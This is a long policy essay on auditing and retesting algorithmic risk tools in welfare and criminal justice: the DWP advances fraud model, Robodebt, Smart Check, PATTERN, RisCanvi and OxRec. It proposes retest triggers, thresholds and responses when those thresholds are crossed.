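DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination and that keeping the model was reasonable and proportionate. It argued that it could not ignore people trying to steal public money, and that asking every claimant for full evidence would delay all the honest ones. It also relied on the employee's review of every referral and the short median delay. Someone who is refused an advance can ask again, and may still be entitled to Universal Credit. These are good reasons to think most wrong referrals do limited harm. They apply less to an honest claimant whom an employee refuses, since asking again means more days without money.

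Critics question whether the model saves enough. According to Schofield, it directly saved less than £5 million in three years by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff then rejected, or at most about £710 per rejection. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, puts the yearly rejections at less than 0.2% of applications and reports that DWP did not say whether the savings exceeded the tool's cost. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project told a sister publication of Trendall's outlet that the figures raise questions about whether the tool is proportionate. Schofield credits DWP's controls as a whole with preventing much more fraud, but doesn't give the model's share.

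Trendall also quotes Amnesty International's objection that DWP may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination". Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* calls the model "riddled with algorithmic bias" and reports that DWP went to court to keep details of its data risks secret. "Riddled" is stronger than the published figures support, because some disparities may reflect real differences in fraud. But that explanation doesn't work well for the older claimants, whose referrals were correct much less often.

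The Public Law Project has complained that DWP won't explain how it would conclude that a system is fair. This objection holds even if the model is as harmless as DWP believes, because two people can disagree about whether 2.80 and 0.58 indicate a minimal concern, and there is no published rule for settling the disagreement.

### What followed

DWP promised to retrain the model and repeat the analysis, but gave no date. In December 2025 it published the model's transparency record, in which Trendall counted 17 redacted fields. Trendall reported in April 2026 that details of the retraining would appear in an "effectiveness assessment" later that year. On 10 July, DWP wrote about that assessment to the Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who scrutinise government spending. The committee published the *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026) on 3 September.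 The letter is the place to check whether DWP retrained the model and whether the gaps narrowed, because neither is clear from two other official statements from 2026.

The first came in August from the IMA, a watchdog for the rights of European citizens in Britain. *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) reports that the IMA closed its inquiry without further action after DWP showed it confidential information. The IMA was satisfied that nationality "is not a risk factor in the model". That rules out the direct use of nationality as an explanation for the 2.27 ratio, but other inputs may be linked to nationality and have much the same effect.

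In October an MP asked for the number of claims AI models had referred for investigation and the rates by protected characteristic. DWP replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". That may be literally correct, since the advances model refers requests to staff for review, but DWP didn't mention the model or give any rates.

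IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November that DWP is testing another model to choose which Universal Credit claims to review. An error by this model could affect someone's continuing income instead of a one-off advance, so DWP should reassess the severity of harm before reusing any of the older model's thresholds.

### Applying DWP's band, and a stricter one

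DWP calls a disparity "notable" if the relative likelihood falls outside a band of 0.80–1.25. Suppose any such result made a retest compulsory. The table applies that rule to DWP's published figures, first with this band and then with a narrower one of 0.90–1.11.

| Group | Referral | Correct referral | Outside 0.80–1.25 | Newly outside 0.90–1.11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | 1.67 | 1.21 | Referral | Correct referral |
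| Aged 25–34 | 1.13 | 1.22 | Neither | Both |
| Aged 45–54 | 1.35 | 0.86 | Referral | Correct referral |
| Aged 55–65 | 2.80 | 0.58 | Both | |
| Aged 66 and over | 49.24 | 0.23 | Both | |
| Non-UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | Referral | Neither |
| Couples | 0.83 | 0.24 | Correct referral | Referral |
| Reported an illness | 0.37 | 0.55 | Both | |

Ten of the 16 results fall outside DWP's band, and five more fall outside the stricter band. But the stricter band triggers a retest for only one additional group, people aged 25 to 34, because the other groups each already had at least one result outside DWP's band. Either band would have triggered a retest of this model, so tightening the band would have mattered less than requiring a retest when results fell outside the existing one.

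DWP decided whether a notable result was a problem by checking whether the group's two ratios were on the same side of 1. For couples both were below 1, so DWP called them consistent and took this as a sign that the model was working. But the ratios differed widely. The model referred couples 0.83 times as often as single claimants, and those referrals were correct only 0.24 times as often. If more than about 21% of single claimants' referrals were correct, couples had more wrong referrals per request than single claimants did, despite having fewer referrals in total.

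### A convention borrowed from hiring

The lower limit of 0.80 is the four-fifths rule from American employment law. Under 1978 federal guidelines, if an employer selects one group at less than four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate, regulators generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact. The upper limit of 1.25 is the same rule with the two groups swapped, since 1 / 0.80 = 1.25. DWP says it already used the rule in its statistics on benefit sanctions, as have other departments, such as the Ministry of Justice.

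Using one convention across government makes statistics easier to compare and stops analysts from treating every tiny difference in a large dataset as important. But nobody derived 0.80 from the harm a wrong referral does to a claimant, and a ratio can't measure that harm without the underlying rates. If a system refers 1 in 1,000 people in one group and 2 in 1,000 in another, the ratio is 2, but there is only one extra referral per 1,000. If the rates are 40% and 48%, the ratio of 1.2 is inside the band, although there are 80 extra referrals per 1,000.

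An agency could set a limit on extra wrong referrals instead. Suppose DWP's model refers 10 of every 1,000 requests in each comparison group, and 3 of the 10 are correct. Based on the published ratios, it would then make about 16 extra wrong referrals per 1,000 requests from people aged 55 to 65, 9 from non-UK nationals and 0.2 from people aged 25 to 34. The stricter band would require a retest for all three groups, but a limit of 5 extra wrong referrals per 1,000 would require one only for the first two.

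The agency can then set the limit according to severity. If a wrong referral means a day's wait, and the agency values that harm at £20, then 5 extra wrong referrals per 1,000 cases do £100 of harm. If the system ended people's benefits, and each mistake did £2,000 of harm, the same limit of £100 per 1,000 cases would permit only one extra mistake in 20,000 cases. Comparing groups could hardly ever detect a difference that small, so an agency that lets a computer end benefits needs some triggers that a single case can set off.

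### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme did enormous damage without any drift. From 2015 to 2019, the government used it to look for benefit overpayments. The system compared the income people had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If it had no fortnightly evidence, it spread the annual figure evenly over the year. Entitlement depended on what someone earned in each fortnight, so the average could be badly wrong for anyone whose income varied.

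A person might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and correctly report no income while on benefits for the other half. Their average income would be A$500 a fortnight. If the benefit fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, the system would calculate an overpayment of A$200 in each of 13 fortnights, for a total debt of A$2,600, even though the person owed nothing.

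People then had to disprove these debts, often with payslips from years earlier. The government conceded in court in 2019 that averaging alone could not establish a debt, and in 2020 it announced refunds for about 470,000 debts worth A$721 million. In 2023, a royal commission called the scheme "crude and cruel".

People wrote the averaging rule, so the scheme falls outside many definitions of AI, including OMB's. A drift monitor would not have helped, because the rule was wrong from the start and its error did not change over time. A legal review before launch could have stopped the scheme, as could comparing calculated debts with real payslips for a random sample of people.

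Appeals also revealed the fault. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled in individual cases that averaging did not prove a debt. The department did not challenge the rulings in a higher court, but it kept averaging. A trigger based on the percentage of successful appeals might have missed a handful of rulings among hundreds of thousands of debts, but one based on the reasoning in those rulings would have required a retest after the first, more than two years before the government stopped averaging.

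### Smart Check

Amsterdam was much more careful with Smart Check, a machine-learning model for choosing which welfare applications caseworkers should investigate. The model used 15 characteristics and left out nationality, gender and age. In early tests it still wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch ones, so the IMA's finding about DWP's inputs can offer little reassurance. The city's team reweighted past cases in the training data, and the gap shrank. In 2023 the city tested the model on live applications for about three months.

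In the live pilot, the bias reversed, and the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did but was no better at finding the applications that needed investigation, and the city abandoned the model.

The pilot covered only about 1,600 applications, so chance may explain part of the reversal. But the correction worked on past cases and not on new ones, and the same could happen to DWP's model after retraining. DWP would need new relative likelihoods from live requests to find out. Stopping was easier for Amsterdam because its caseworkers were still choosing cases in the usual way. A department that relies on a model every day faces a harder choice about whether to suspend it during a retest.

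### Triggers for a benefits agency

The agency should first establish how its system affects people. Choosing someone for an extra check usually takes up their time, while denying or ending a benefit can lead to the loss of their home. If staff approve nearly every refusal that a system recommends, the agency should treat the system as one that denies benefits, regardless of the official process. The numbers below are examples for a decision-maker to replace.

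| Event or measurement | System that selects people for extra checks | System that denies or ends benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the law | Retest within three months | Retest before the change takes effect |
| New benefit rates | Retest if the share of people flagged moves by more than a fifth | Work through a set of test cases by hand before the rates apply, and retest if any result differs |
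| New form or data source | Retest if blank or unusual values increase | Retest before using the new data |
| New group of claimants | Retest on the group's first 500 cases | Staff decide these cases unaided until a retest is complete |
| Gap between groups | 5 extra wrong referrals per 1,000 cases | Any wrongful decision with a cause likely to affect others in the group |
| Appeal reversals | 16 or more in the last 50 appeals | 14 or more in the last 50, or a single reversal whose reasoning applies to other cases |
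| Longest time between full tests | 12 months | 6 months |

A routine increase in benefit rates can change whom a fraud model flags. Suppose a model rates requests above £1,000 as risky. If benefit rates rise by 3%, a claimant who would have asked for £980 may now ask for £1,009 and exceed that threshold, although their circumstances haven't changed. The agency knows the date of the increase months ahead, so it can run last year's requests through the model at the new rates and see how many more people the model would flag.

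Changes to forms and data sources also need advance notice, but a different team often makes them. The people who run the benefits website should have to notify the model's owner before they reword a question or make it optional. If the system can end benefits, the owner should also be able to delay the change until the retest is done.

The two appeal thresholds differ because a missed fault does more harm when the system denies benefits. Suppose appeals normally succeed 20% of the time, and a fault raises this to 30%. A threshold of 16 reversals in 50 appeals gives a false alarm about 3% of the time but misses the fault 57% of the time. Lowering the threshold to 14 raises false alarms to 11% and reduces missed faults to 33%.

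These counts are useful only if the agency can link appeals to the system. DWP's transparency record says that people can appeal payment decisions as standard, "with no distinct process for the model". Reviewers should not know which requests the model referred, but an analyst can match appeals to referrals afterwards. DWP's model selects people for checks, so most of its triggers belong in the middle column. The stricter appeal rule should still cover refused advances, because a wrong refusal leaves someone without money. If few people appeal, a second employee can reassess a random sample of refused requests without seeing the first decision, and the agency can count how often the two decisions differ.

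## Setting triggers for criminal risk assessment tools

PATTERN, the tool that gave Daniel 41 points, has a retest date set by law, which DWP's advances model lacks. The First Step Act, as quoted in the National Institute of Justice's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021), requires the attorney general's yearly review to include a statistical validation, a check that prisoners can lower their scores by making progress in prison, and a comparison of reoffending rates to find unwarranted disparities between groups. The provision sets no AUC, error rate or size of disparity that would count as failure.

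### Errors from before the launch

The First Step Act gave the Justice Department 210 days to produce a risk assessment tool, and a government shutdown took up part of that time. The developers fitted the tool, PATTERN, to about 149,000 people who left federal prison between October 2008 and September 2013, then checked it on about 74,000 who left in the next two years. The Bureau of Prisons began using version 1.2 in January 2020.

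That August, the institute hired two outside consultants, Rhys Hester and Ryan Labrecque, for the yearly review. They started with the data and the code, and found misprints in the scoring sheets. For example, the women's scale for violent reoffending gave criminal history twice the points it should have. They also found mistakes in the data used to set the points. The developers had used people's age at release, although staff score age at the time of assessment. They had counted joining a programme as completing it, and each day of work in the prison industries as a separate completed programme.

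When the consultants corrected the data and refitted the model, 37 of the 60 weights changed. Among people in custody on 28 November 2020, the new weights moved 5,130 men (2,337 up and 2,793 down) and 348 women across the line between low and medium risk, which determines who can earn the extra credit. The department concluded that the errors had not reduced anyone's credits, because the pandemic had halted so many programmes. But the Bureau was also using PATTERN scores to help choose which prisoners could serve their time at home during the pandemic.

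The institute then postponed the revalidation until the tool was fixed, so the first annual report contained no new test of PATTERN's predictive accuracy. The report's original version included a promise to reassess the 14,170 people whose risk category differed under the new weights. A revised version reduced that to the 1,745 affected by the misprints, because the attorney general had not approved the new weights. The new weights took effect in April 2022, 15 months later.

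A test of ranking accuracy would probably not have exposed these errors. The developers had reported AUCs of 0.77 to 0.79 for the faulty version, and the rebuilt version, 1.3, scored 0.75 to 0.78 on people released in the same two years. The consultants found the errors by reading the code, and a retest of a high-stakes tool should always include a code review.

### What the later reviews tested

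The National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) contained the first real revalidation. The institute's *2022 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2023) came next and added one-year and two-year outcomes to the usual three-year follow-up. The fourth came out in August 2024. The years in this table end on September 30.

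| Published | People tested | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | None | None |
| December 2021 | 74,375 released in 2014 and 2015; 42,353 in 2016; 38,333 in 2017 | 0.75–0.79 |
| March 2023 | 37,874 released in 2018 | 0.76–0.78 |
| August 2024 | 40,293 released in 2019 | 0.745–0.776 |

The AUCs are for each person's last assessment before release. Scores from the first assessment had somewhat lower AUCs, probably because people change during a sentence.

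The December 2021 review also reported errors in how staff filled in the form. When the Bureau's researchers recalculated the risk category of everyone in custody by computer, more than 20% of the results differed from the category staff had recorded by hand. Staff had entered only the final category in the database, so the researchers had to get paper files from regional offices to find where the scoring went wrong. The Bureau automated the scoring in August 2021.

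An accuracy test could not have caught this, because the reviewers calculate each person's score by computer from old records, which tests the scale as staff should have applied it. A smaller mismatch of this kind remained in the fourth review. The Bureau counts prisoners on the waiting list for a high-school equivalency course as enrolled, while the reviewers count them as not taking part. On the general scales, enrolment takes off one point for men and three for women, so the difference matters only for people close to a cut-off.

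### A disparity that grew

To test for racial disparities, the reviewers compared people of different races who had the same score. If the score means the same thing for every race, these people should reoffend at the same rate. The table shows how far PATTERN's general scale overstated each group's chance of reoffending within three years, relative to white people of the same sex and score. A minus sign means the scale understated it.

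| Percentage points | Released 2014–15 | 2016 | 2017 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 0.5 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 6.6 |
| Black women | 5.8 | 7.1 | 6.4 | 7.9 |
| Hispanic men | 2.1 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| Native American men | −13.7 | −15.3 | −14.1 | −12.5 |
| AUC, all men | 0.784 | 0.790 | 0.789 | 0.775 |

The first figure for Black men is small enough to be due to chance. A single validation on the 2014–15 releases would have passed the men's scale on this point, and only repeated tests showed the gap developing. The AUC barely changed over the same period.

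The 2019 gap for Black men equals about six points on the scale. Their odds of reoffending were 0.71 times those of white men with the same score. Each point multiplies the odds by roughly 1.06, so six points multiply them by about 1.4, which is 1/0.71. If Daniel is Black, his 41 points therefore correspond on average to the risk of a white man with about 35, who would be in the low category and earn the extra credit. Subtracting six points from every Black man's score would remove the average gap, but US constitutional law rarely lets the government treat people differently by race. The same subtraction would also be wrong for the violence scale, which understated Black men's risk by 4.9 points.

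Nobody knows exactly why the gap grew. The National Institute of Justice suggests that arrest rates may have changed differently for different groups, but notes that this can't fully explain the result for Black women, whose risk the tool overstated from the start. In September 2023 the Bureau announced work with the University of California, Berkeley, on measuring reconviction instead of rearrest. The change might reduce the disparity if some of it comes from policing, but the institute could not say when the data would be ready.

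### What changed because of the reviews

The reviews also contributed to a change in the cut-offs. In December 2021 the consultants had proposed ending men's low-risk category on the general scale at 32 points. The attorney general raised that to 39 in April 2022, partly to reduce racial disparities in who could earn extra credit. If Daniel had finished a second programme and scored 38, he would have been medium risk under the consultants' version and low risk under the attorney general's.

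The next table shows roughly what the higher cut-off did. It compares 2017 releases, sorted by the proposed cut-offs, with 2019 releases, sorted by the new ones, so some of the change may come from differences between the two years.

| Men, general scale | Proposed cut-offs | New cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Black men who did not reoffend but were medium or high risk | 50% | 41% |
| White men who did not reoffend but were medium or high risk | 24% | 19% |
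| Black men who reoffended but were minimum or low risk | 14% | 23% |
| White men who reoffended but were minimum or low risk | 28% | 37% |

After the change, fewer men who did not reoffend missed out on credit, and more men who did reoffend could earn it. The department acknowledged that the change did not alter what each score meant. Black men with 41 points still had a lower average risk than white men with the same score.

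In 2022 the institute also consulted outside experts, and the Justice Department held two sessions with interested groups, some of which wanted to define reoffending by conviction. None of this had closed the gap by the fourth review.

### Judging the yearly duty

The yearly duty deserves credit for the first review, which found errors that monitoring was unlikely to catch.

It did less well at producing fresh evidence. The gaps between reports were 11, 15 and 17 months. The three-year follow-up for the August 2024 report had ended almost two years before the report appeared, because it took that long to collect, analyse and publish the data.

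More seriously, none of the people in the first four reviews had a PATTERN score in prison. All had left before the Bureau started using it in January 2020, so the reviewers had to reconstruct their scores. The fifth review was to cover releases from October 2019 to September 2020, including the first people whom staff had scored before release. The institute warned that these results would be hard to interpret because the pandemic and the unrest of summer 2020 may have changed both early releases and arrests.

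The other weakness is that no result required anyone to act. The institute calls PATTERN a "strong and valid predictor" and calls the racial disparity its leading concern, and the figures support both descriptions. But the Act requires only that disparities be reduced "to the greatest extent possible", and an agency can always argue that it has done what was possible. The fourth review labels an AUC of at least 0.714 strong and one of at least 0.639 moderate, but neither is a pass mark. Five of its 120 results for racial groups were below moderate, all on the women's violence scale in groups of 96 and 248 women, where the sensible response is to collect more data.

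Suppose the law had required a decision whenever the gap between any group and white people with the same score passed 5 percentage points. Both general scales would have passed that limit in December 2021, the women's by overstating Black women's risk and the men's by understating Native American men's. A rule that compared only Black and white men would have required a decision by August 2024, or in December 2021 if the limit had been 3 points. The department might still have kept the tool, but it would have had to explain why.

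### Intervals in state law

State laws set different revalidation requirements for pretrial tools, which estimate whether defendants will miss court or commit a new offence before trial. Section 1320.35 of California's Penal Code, added in 2019, required pretrial agencies to validate their tools by 1 July 2021 and at least once every three years after that. The validation must cover accuracy and bias by gender, race and ethnicity. New York's bail law requires regular revalidation but gives no interval, so an agency could decide to revalidate only every ten years. Neither law specifies what results would make a tool fail validation.

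Three years is a long time between tests of a pretrial tool. Many defendants' cases end within months, so a county could check the previous year's predictions every year. In a county that scores 10,000 people a year, a new fault could go undetected for 30,000 scores. Federal prisons must retest their tool every year, even though its outcomes take three years to observe. If outcome delay were the only consideration, it would make more sense to test pretrial tools every year and the prison tool every three years.

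California's rule is cheap enough for small counties to follow. A county with 400 defendants a year would learn little from testing its tool every year on its own data, though it could pool that data with neighbours that use the same tool in the same way.

### Why reform should be a trigger

A bail reform can make a risk assessment tool inaccurate on the day the reform takes effect. The tool was trained on data about how often people missed court under the old system, when perhaps nobody reminded them of the date or helped them get there. The reform fixes some of those problems, but the tool still predicts the old rate. Koepke and Robinson (2018) call these outdated forecasts "zombie predictions" in *Danger Ahead*.

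Suppose 20% of a tool's middle risk group used to miss court, and text reminders cut this to 15%. For every 1,000 people in the group, the tool still predicts that 200 will miss court, when only 150 will. A judge who detains anyone with a predicted risk above 18% would then jail people whose real risk is below that limit. Because they are in jail, nobody can observe how many would have turned up.

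But some reforms may also make the released group riskier, because judges start to release people they used to detain. The group's overall rate of missed hearings may then hold steady or even rise, so the agency should compare predictions with outcomes separately within each band of scores. Even then, it has no past outcomes for the kinds of people judges always used to detain, so it can't assume that the tool overstates their risk.

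The agency can retest the tool only once there are post-reform outcomes, but it knows the date of the reform in advance and can prepare. To tell 15% from 20% with a 5% chance of each kind of error, it needs outcomes for about 620 released people in the band. A busy court could have those within a few months, so waiting for the next three-yearly test would be hard to justify.

PATTERN may have a similar problem. Its weights are based on people released before the First Step Act, which was meant to reduce reoffending by rewarding prisoners for taking part in programmes. If the Act works, scores based on those earlier prisoners will tend to be too high. The tool's programme items also leave out some courses that now earn credit under the Act, because the earlier data did not cover them, so a prisoner can complete one of these courses and see no change in his score.

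### Harm that builds up over repeated use

The tests described so far compare one score with one later outcome. But courts and prisons score the same people repeatedly, and one decision can affect the next score. *Feedback Effects in Repeat-Use Criminal Risk Assessments* (Laufer, 2020) simulates this using an urn of coloured balls, a standard probability model. Each ball drawn goes back with another of the same colour, so drawing a colour makes it more likely to be drawn again. In the simulations, a bias too small for a one-time validation to detect could grow over successive decisions into an obvious difference between groups.

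PATTERN's point system illustrates how this might happen. Suppose two men behave the same way and would each score 34 on the general scale, which is low risk. After an arrest, a pretrial tool puts one just above the cut-off for detention and the other just below. The detained man is more likely to plead guilty, as Dobbie and colleagues found in Miami and Philadelphia. If his conviction moves him up one criminal history band, he gains 8 points. At his next federal assessment he scores 42, which is medium risk, while the other man still scores 34.

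Both tools could pass validation. People with more convictions are rearrested more often, so the higher score may be accurate. The harm came from a difference of about a point at the first hearing, which testing either tool alone cannot reveal.

An agency can check whether decisions based on risk scores affect people's later scores by following those who were just above and just below a cut-off when it first scored them. They were nearly alike at the time, so if their scores are far apart several years later, the decision is the likely cause. This requires linked court and prison records, which many places don't have. Laufer's simulation shows that the effect is possible, but measuring its size in a particular court would require real records.

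### Why replacing a model has a cost

If a model does badly on a test, an agency may want to replace it with a better one. Research on RisCanvi, which prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009, suggests why replacement can be necessary and what its drawbacks are.

RisCanvi uses 43 facts about a prisoner to estimate the risk of a new prison sentence within five years of release. Working out who has reoffended is slow, because someone may return to prison for a crime that predates the earlier sentence. Staff did not do this regularly, so the tool often lacked up-to-date data. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) turned the legal rules into a program and refined it with the Catalan justice department's researchers until its labels matched theirs. They then applied it to 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019, 17 times as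 many as in RisCanvi's current training data.

The tool in use performed poorly. It correctly classified 71.5% of the people released in 2019, but 71% of those released did not return to prison, so a tool that predicted no reoffending would have been about as accurate. It missed 84% of those who did return. Without a regular supply of outcome data, setting a retest date would have helped little. A law that sets a retest interval should also pay for someone to label the outcomes.

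Singh and Castillo then built new models, each a short list of whole-number points like PATTERN's. They kept 78 that were about equally accurate and had similar gaps in error rates between groups. For nearly 70% of the people released in 2019, all 78 models produced the same result. Two models picked at random produced the same result for a random person 91% of the time, and the disagreements mostly involved people near the cut-off. Singh and Castillo stress that this is much better than the theoretical worst case. They also suggest that their extra requirements, such as never letting progress in prison raise a score, may have made the models more alike, so looser requirements might produce more disagreement.

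Still, if an agency swapped one of these models for another, about 9 people in 100 would change category, on average, with no gain in accuracy and no change in their behaviour. This is an inference, because the study didn't test a series of real updates. In the real case of PATTERN, the corrected weights put 10.9% of men and 9.8% of women in a different category, while the AUC stayed much the same. There was a good reason for that change, because the old weights were based on mistakes.

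The 78 models also differed widely in how many points they gave for the same fact. Replacing a model can therefore change the scoring rules that people have planned around. On PATTERN's general scale for men, a high-school diploma took off 4 points in version 1.2 but takes off 2 in version 1.3, while the reduction for completing one programme rose from 2 points to 3. A man who earned his diploma to lower his score lost half the benefit. The change can also affect credit, because prisoners get the extra five days only if their risk has not risen over two assessments in a row.

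Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any of the models produces, on the principle that doubt should favour the person facing punishment. Compared with their ordinary points models, this cut false alarms from 43% to 28% of the people who didn't return to prison, but raised missed cases from 17% to 31% of those who did. An agency changing models could use a narrower version, running the old and new models side by side and giving each person the lower category until the next assessment. It shouldn't do this if it is replacing the old model for understating risk, because the people whose risk was understated would keep their faulty scores.

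### Triggers for detention, parole and programme placement

The effect of a risk score on a person depends on the decision it informs. In a detention hearing, it can send someone to jail within minutes. In a parole or early-release decision, it can add months to a sentence a court has already imposed. In programme placement, it determines who gets a course first. The numbers below are suggestions for a decision-maker to replace, and a gap in either direction counts.

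| Event or measurement | Pretrial detention | Parole or early release | Programme placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail or sentencing reform | Retest once about 620 people in a score band have outcomes | Retest on one-year outcomes | Include in the next scheduled test |
| Gap between predicted and actual rates | 3 percentage points | 5 points | 10 points |
| Gap between groups with the same score | 3 points | 5 points | 10 points |
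| Recorded category differs from a recalculated one | 1% of a sample | 2% | 5% |
| New model, weights or cut-offs | Full test before use, including who changes category | Full test before use, including who changes category | Comparison on past cases before use |
| New use of the score | Retest before the first hearing | Retest before the first decision | Retest within six months |
| Longest time between full tests | 12 months | 12 months | 3 years |

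The stricter limits need more data. If 20% of a group is expected to miss court, detecting a gap of 3 percentage points takes about 1,800 outcomes, compared with 620 for a gap of 5 points, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing a real gap. A small county that can't collect 1,800 outcomes in a year should pool its cases or accept more false alarms, and state its choice in its decision record.

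For parole, the yearly test can use one-year outcomes as an early check while three-year outcomes build up. The fourth review of PATTERN suggests this is reasonable. For men's general reoffending, the AUC was 0.750 after one year and 0.775 after three, and the institute found much the same racial disparities at every length of follow-up.

For very small groups, the agency should combine several years of releases before applying the limits. The general scale overstated the risk of Asian women by 9.9 points in the 2019 releases, but the group included only 96 women, so the result could have been due to chance.

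In programme placement, the harm can come from scores that understate risk. Among Native American men whom PATTERN's general scale rated minimum or low risk, 53% reoffended within three years, compared with 26% of white men with those ratings. If a prison offers its courses to higher-risk people first, some of these men will miss out on help they need. Even the loosest limit in the table would have caught this in every group of releases from 2014–15 onwards for which the earlier table gives a figure.

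Some tools belong in more than one column. PATTERN affects early release and priority for some programmes, and during the pandemic officials also used it to help decide which prisoners to send home. Singh and Castillo cite press reports of cases in Catalonia in which prison staff reviewed a high RisCanvi score and lowered it, giving reasons, but prosecutors quoted the original score when opposing parole. A tool with several uses should follow the strictest column that applies to any of them, including uses that its owners know about but never approved.

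## What must follow when a threshold is crossed

A full retest can take months, and people keep claiming benefits and appearing in court while it runs. The agency has to decide how to use the system in the meantime, what result will count as a pass, and what to do for people a fault has already harmed. These decisions are much harder to make after a threshold is crossed than before, as the Dutch probation services discovered in 2025.

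Dutch probation staff had to run a tool called OxRec before advising prosecutors, courts and prisons about a suspect or offender. It estimates the chance of another offence within two years. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, a report by the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid), found that the software had contained errors since its launch in 2018. It used the formula for people in detention on people outside it, and vice versa, and one weight for drug problems was 0.512 instead of 0.571. The inspectors compared the faulty scores with correct ones for every possible combination of answers. The software had put about 21% of the combinations in the wrong category for general reoffending and 6% for violent reoffending. Two-thirds of the errors for general reoffending were too low. The shares among real people may differ, because some combinations are more common than others.

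The inspectors warned the services in July 2025. The services corrected the swapped formulas that autumn but kept using OxRec until 12 February 2026. At the 2023–24 rate of 43,500 uses a year, staff would have run it about 25,000 more times in those seven months. In *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het gebruik van foutieve algoritmes bij de reclassering*, the state secretary for justice, Van Bruggen (2026), told parliament that staff first needed new working arrangements and that the services could not responsibly have stopped sooner. That may be true, but an agency can write those arrangements before it launches a tool.

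### Five responses

| Response | What the agency does | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Looks for the cause while the system runs as before | After every alarm; enough by itself for a staff search tool |
| Add human review | Has an employee decide each adverse case independently | A fault is possible and mistakes are serious |
| Narrow the use | Stops using the system for one group, office or type of decision | The evidence points to a particular part of the system |
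| Suspend | Has staff decide every case unaided | A serious fault is likely or confirmed |
| Withdraw | Ends the system for good | It is unlawful, or a retest shows it is no better than the alternative |

Human review protects people only if the reviewer is free to disagree. Dutch probation staff saw the OxRec score immediately before giving their final judgement and had to justify any departure from it. A training podcast told them that their judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin. Their judgement matched the OxRec score in 78% of cases, though nobody knows how often it would have matched if they hadn't seen the score. During a retest, reviewers should record their decision before they see the score, or not see it at all.

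Narrowing a system's use can quickly remove much of the harm. In July 2025, the probation services could have dropped OxRec's general score and kept its violence score, which had far fewer category errors. When they suspended OxRec, they kept three other tools, used for sexual offences, because the inspectors had found no errors in that software. This was lenient, because the services had no evidence that anyone had validated two of the three on Dutch offenders.

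An agency that suspends a system needs a working substitute. Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026) describes how the Dutch probation services work while OxRec is suspended. Staff continue to assess risk with a structured questionnaire, and a colleague may check the advice. The services plan to bring OxRec back, but only after verifying all of its software.

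### Comparing the model with its replacement

Caseworkers and judges make mistakes too, so suspending a model can do more harm than leaving it running. Suppose a benefits model gets 10% of cases wrong when it is sound and 25% wrong when it is faulty, while caseworkers alone get 15% wrong. If the chance of a fault is p, the model's expected error rate is

10% × (1 − p) + 25% × p = 10% + 15% × p

The model's expected error rate is higher than the caseworkers' 15% only if p is above one-third. If p is 20%, it is 13%. Suspending the model during a retest that covers 3,000 cases would then cause about 60 more mistakes.

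If p is 64%, the model's expected rate is 19.6%, and suspending it would prevent about 138 mistakes. If having caseworkers do the work costs an extra £60,000, suspension is worthwhile when each mistake does more than about £435 of harm. That would justify suspending a system whose mistakes wrongly end people's benefits, at £2,000 of harm each, but not one whose mistakes cause a day's delay, at £20 each.

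More severe harm makes the £60,000 matter less, but it doesn't change the one-third, because it also makes the caseworkers' mistakes worse. Crossing the detention tool's 2% threshold is therefore a good reason to retest it, but not to suspend it. An alarm on a high-stakes system should lead to independent human review the same day. The agency should then suspend the system if the investigation shows that a fault is likely, or if it can't rule out a serious one by a fixed date. A low-stakes system can usually keep running until the retest is finished.

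To make this comparison, an agency needs an error rate for the people who would take over, and it should measure that in advance. It could regularly give caseworkers a random sample of cases without the model's scores and check their decisions in the same way as the model's. OMB already requires American agencies to compare a high-impact system's expected benefits with existing processes before launch. DWP kept its advances model running while it planned to retrain it. It compares the model with random selection, which doesn't show how well staff would choose cases.

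### What a sound retest needs

Retesting should start with the installed software. Testers can invent a few people, calculate their scores by hand and compare the results with the software's. Entering the same person twice, once as detained and once as not, would have exposed OxRec's swapped formulas in an afternoon. The developer had validated the tool on Dutch data at the services' request, but the software that staff used didn't match the published formula.

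The retest should use cases that the developers have never used, drawn from the people whom the system now scores. OxRec's weights came from Swedish prisoners between 2001 and 2009, yet the Dutch services also used it on suspects and on offenders who had never been in prison. Its AUC was 0.75 in Sweden and 0.68 in the Netherlands. The definitions of 11 of the 13 inputs had also changed. The Swedish researchers counted only paid work as employment, while Dutch staff also counted volunteering and caring for children. Testers should therefore use the answers that staff actually record.

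The agency should fix the pass criteria before anyone sees the results, and require evidence that the model is sound rather than just a failure to find faults. Suppose an eligibility model may wrongly stop payments to no more than 1% of eligible claimants. If testers check 100 eligible claimants and find no mistakes, the true rate could still be almost 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. A better rule would be to check 2,000 and pass the model if there are 12 mistakes or fewer. A model with a true rate of 1% would pass only about 4% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.5% would pass about 79% of the time. An agency that wants fewer good models to fail has to check more cases.

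Each group that the system might treat differently needs its own result and pass criterion. If a group is too small to test, the report should list it as untested, so that nobody mistakes a lack of data for a pass.

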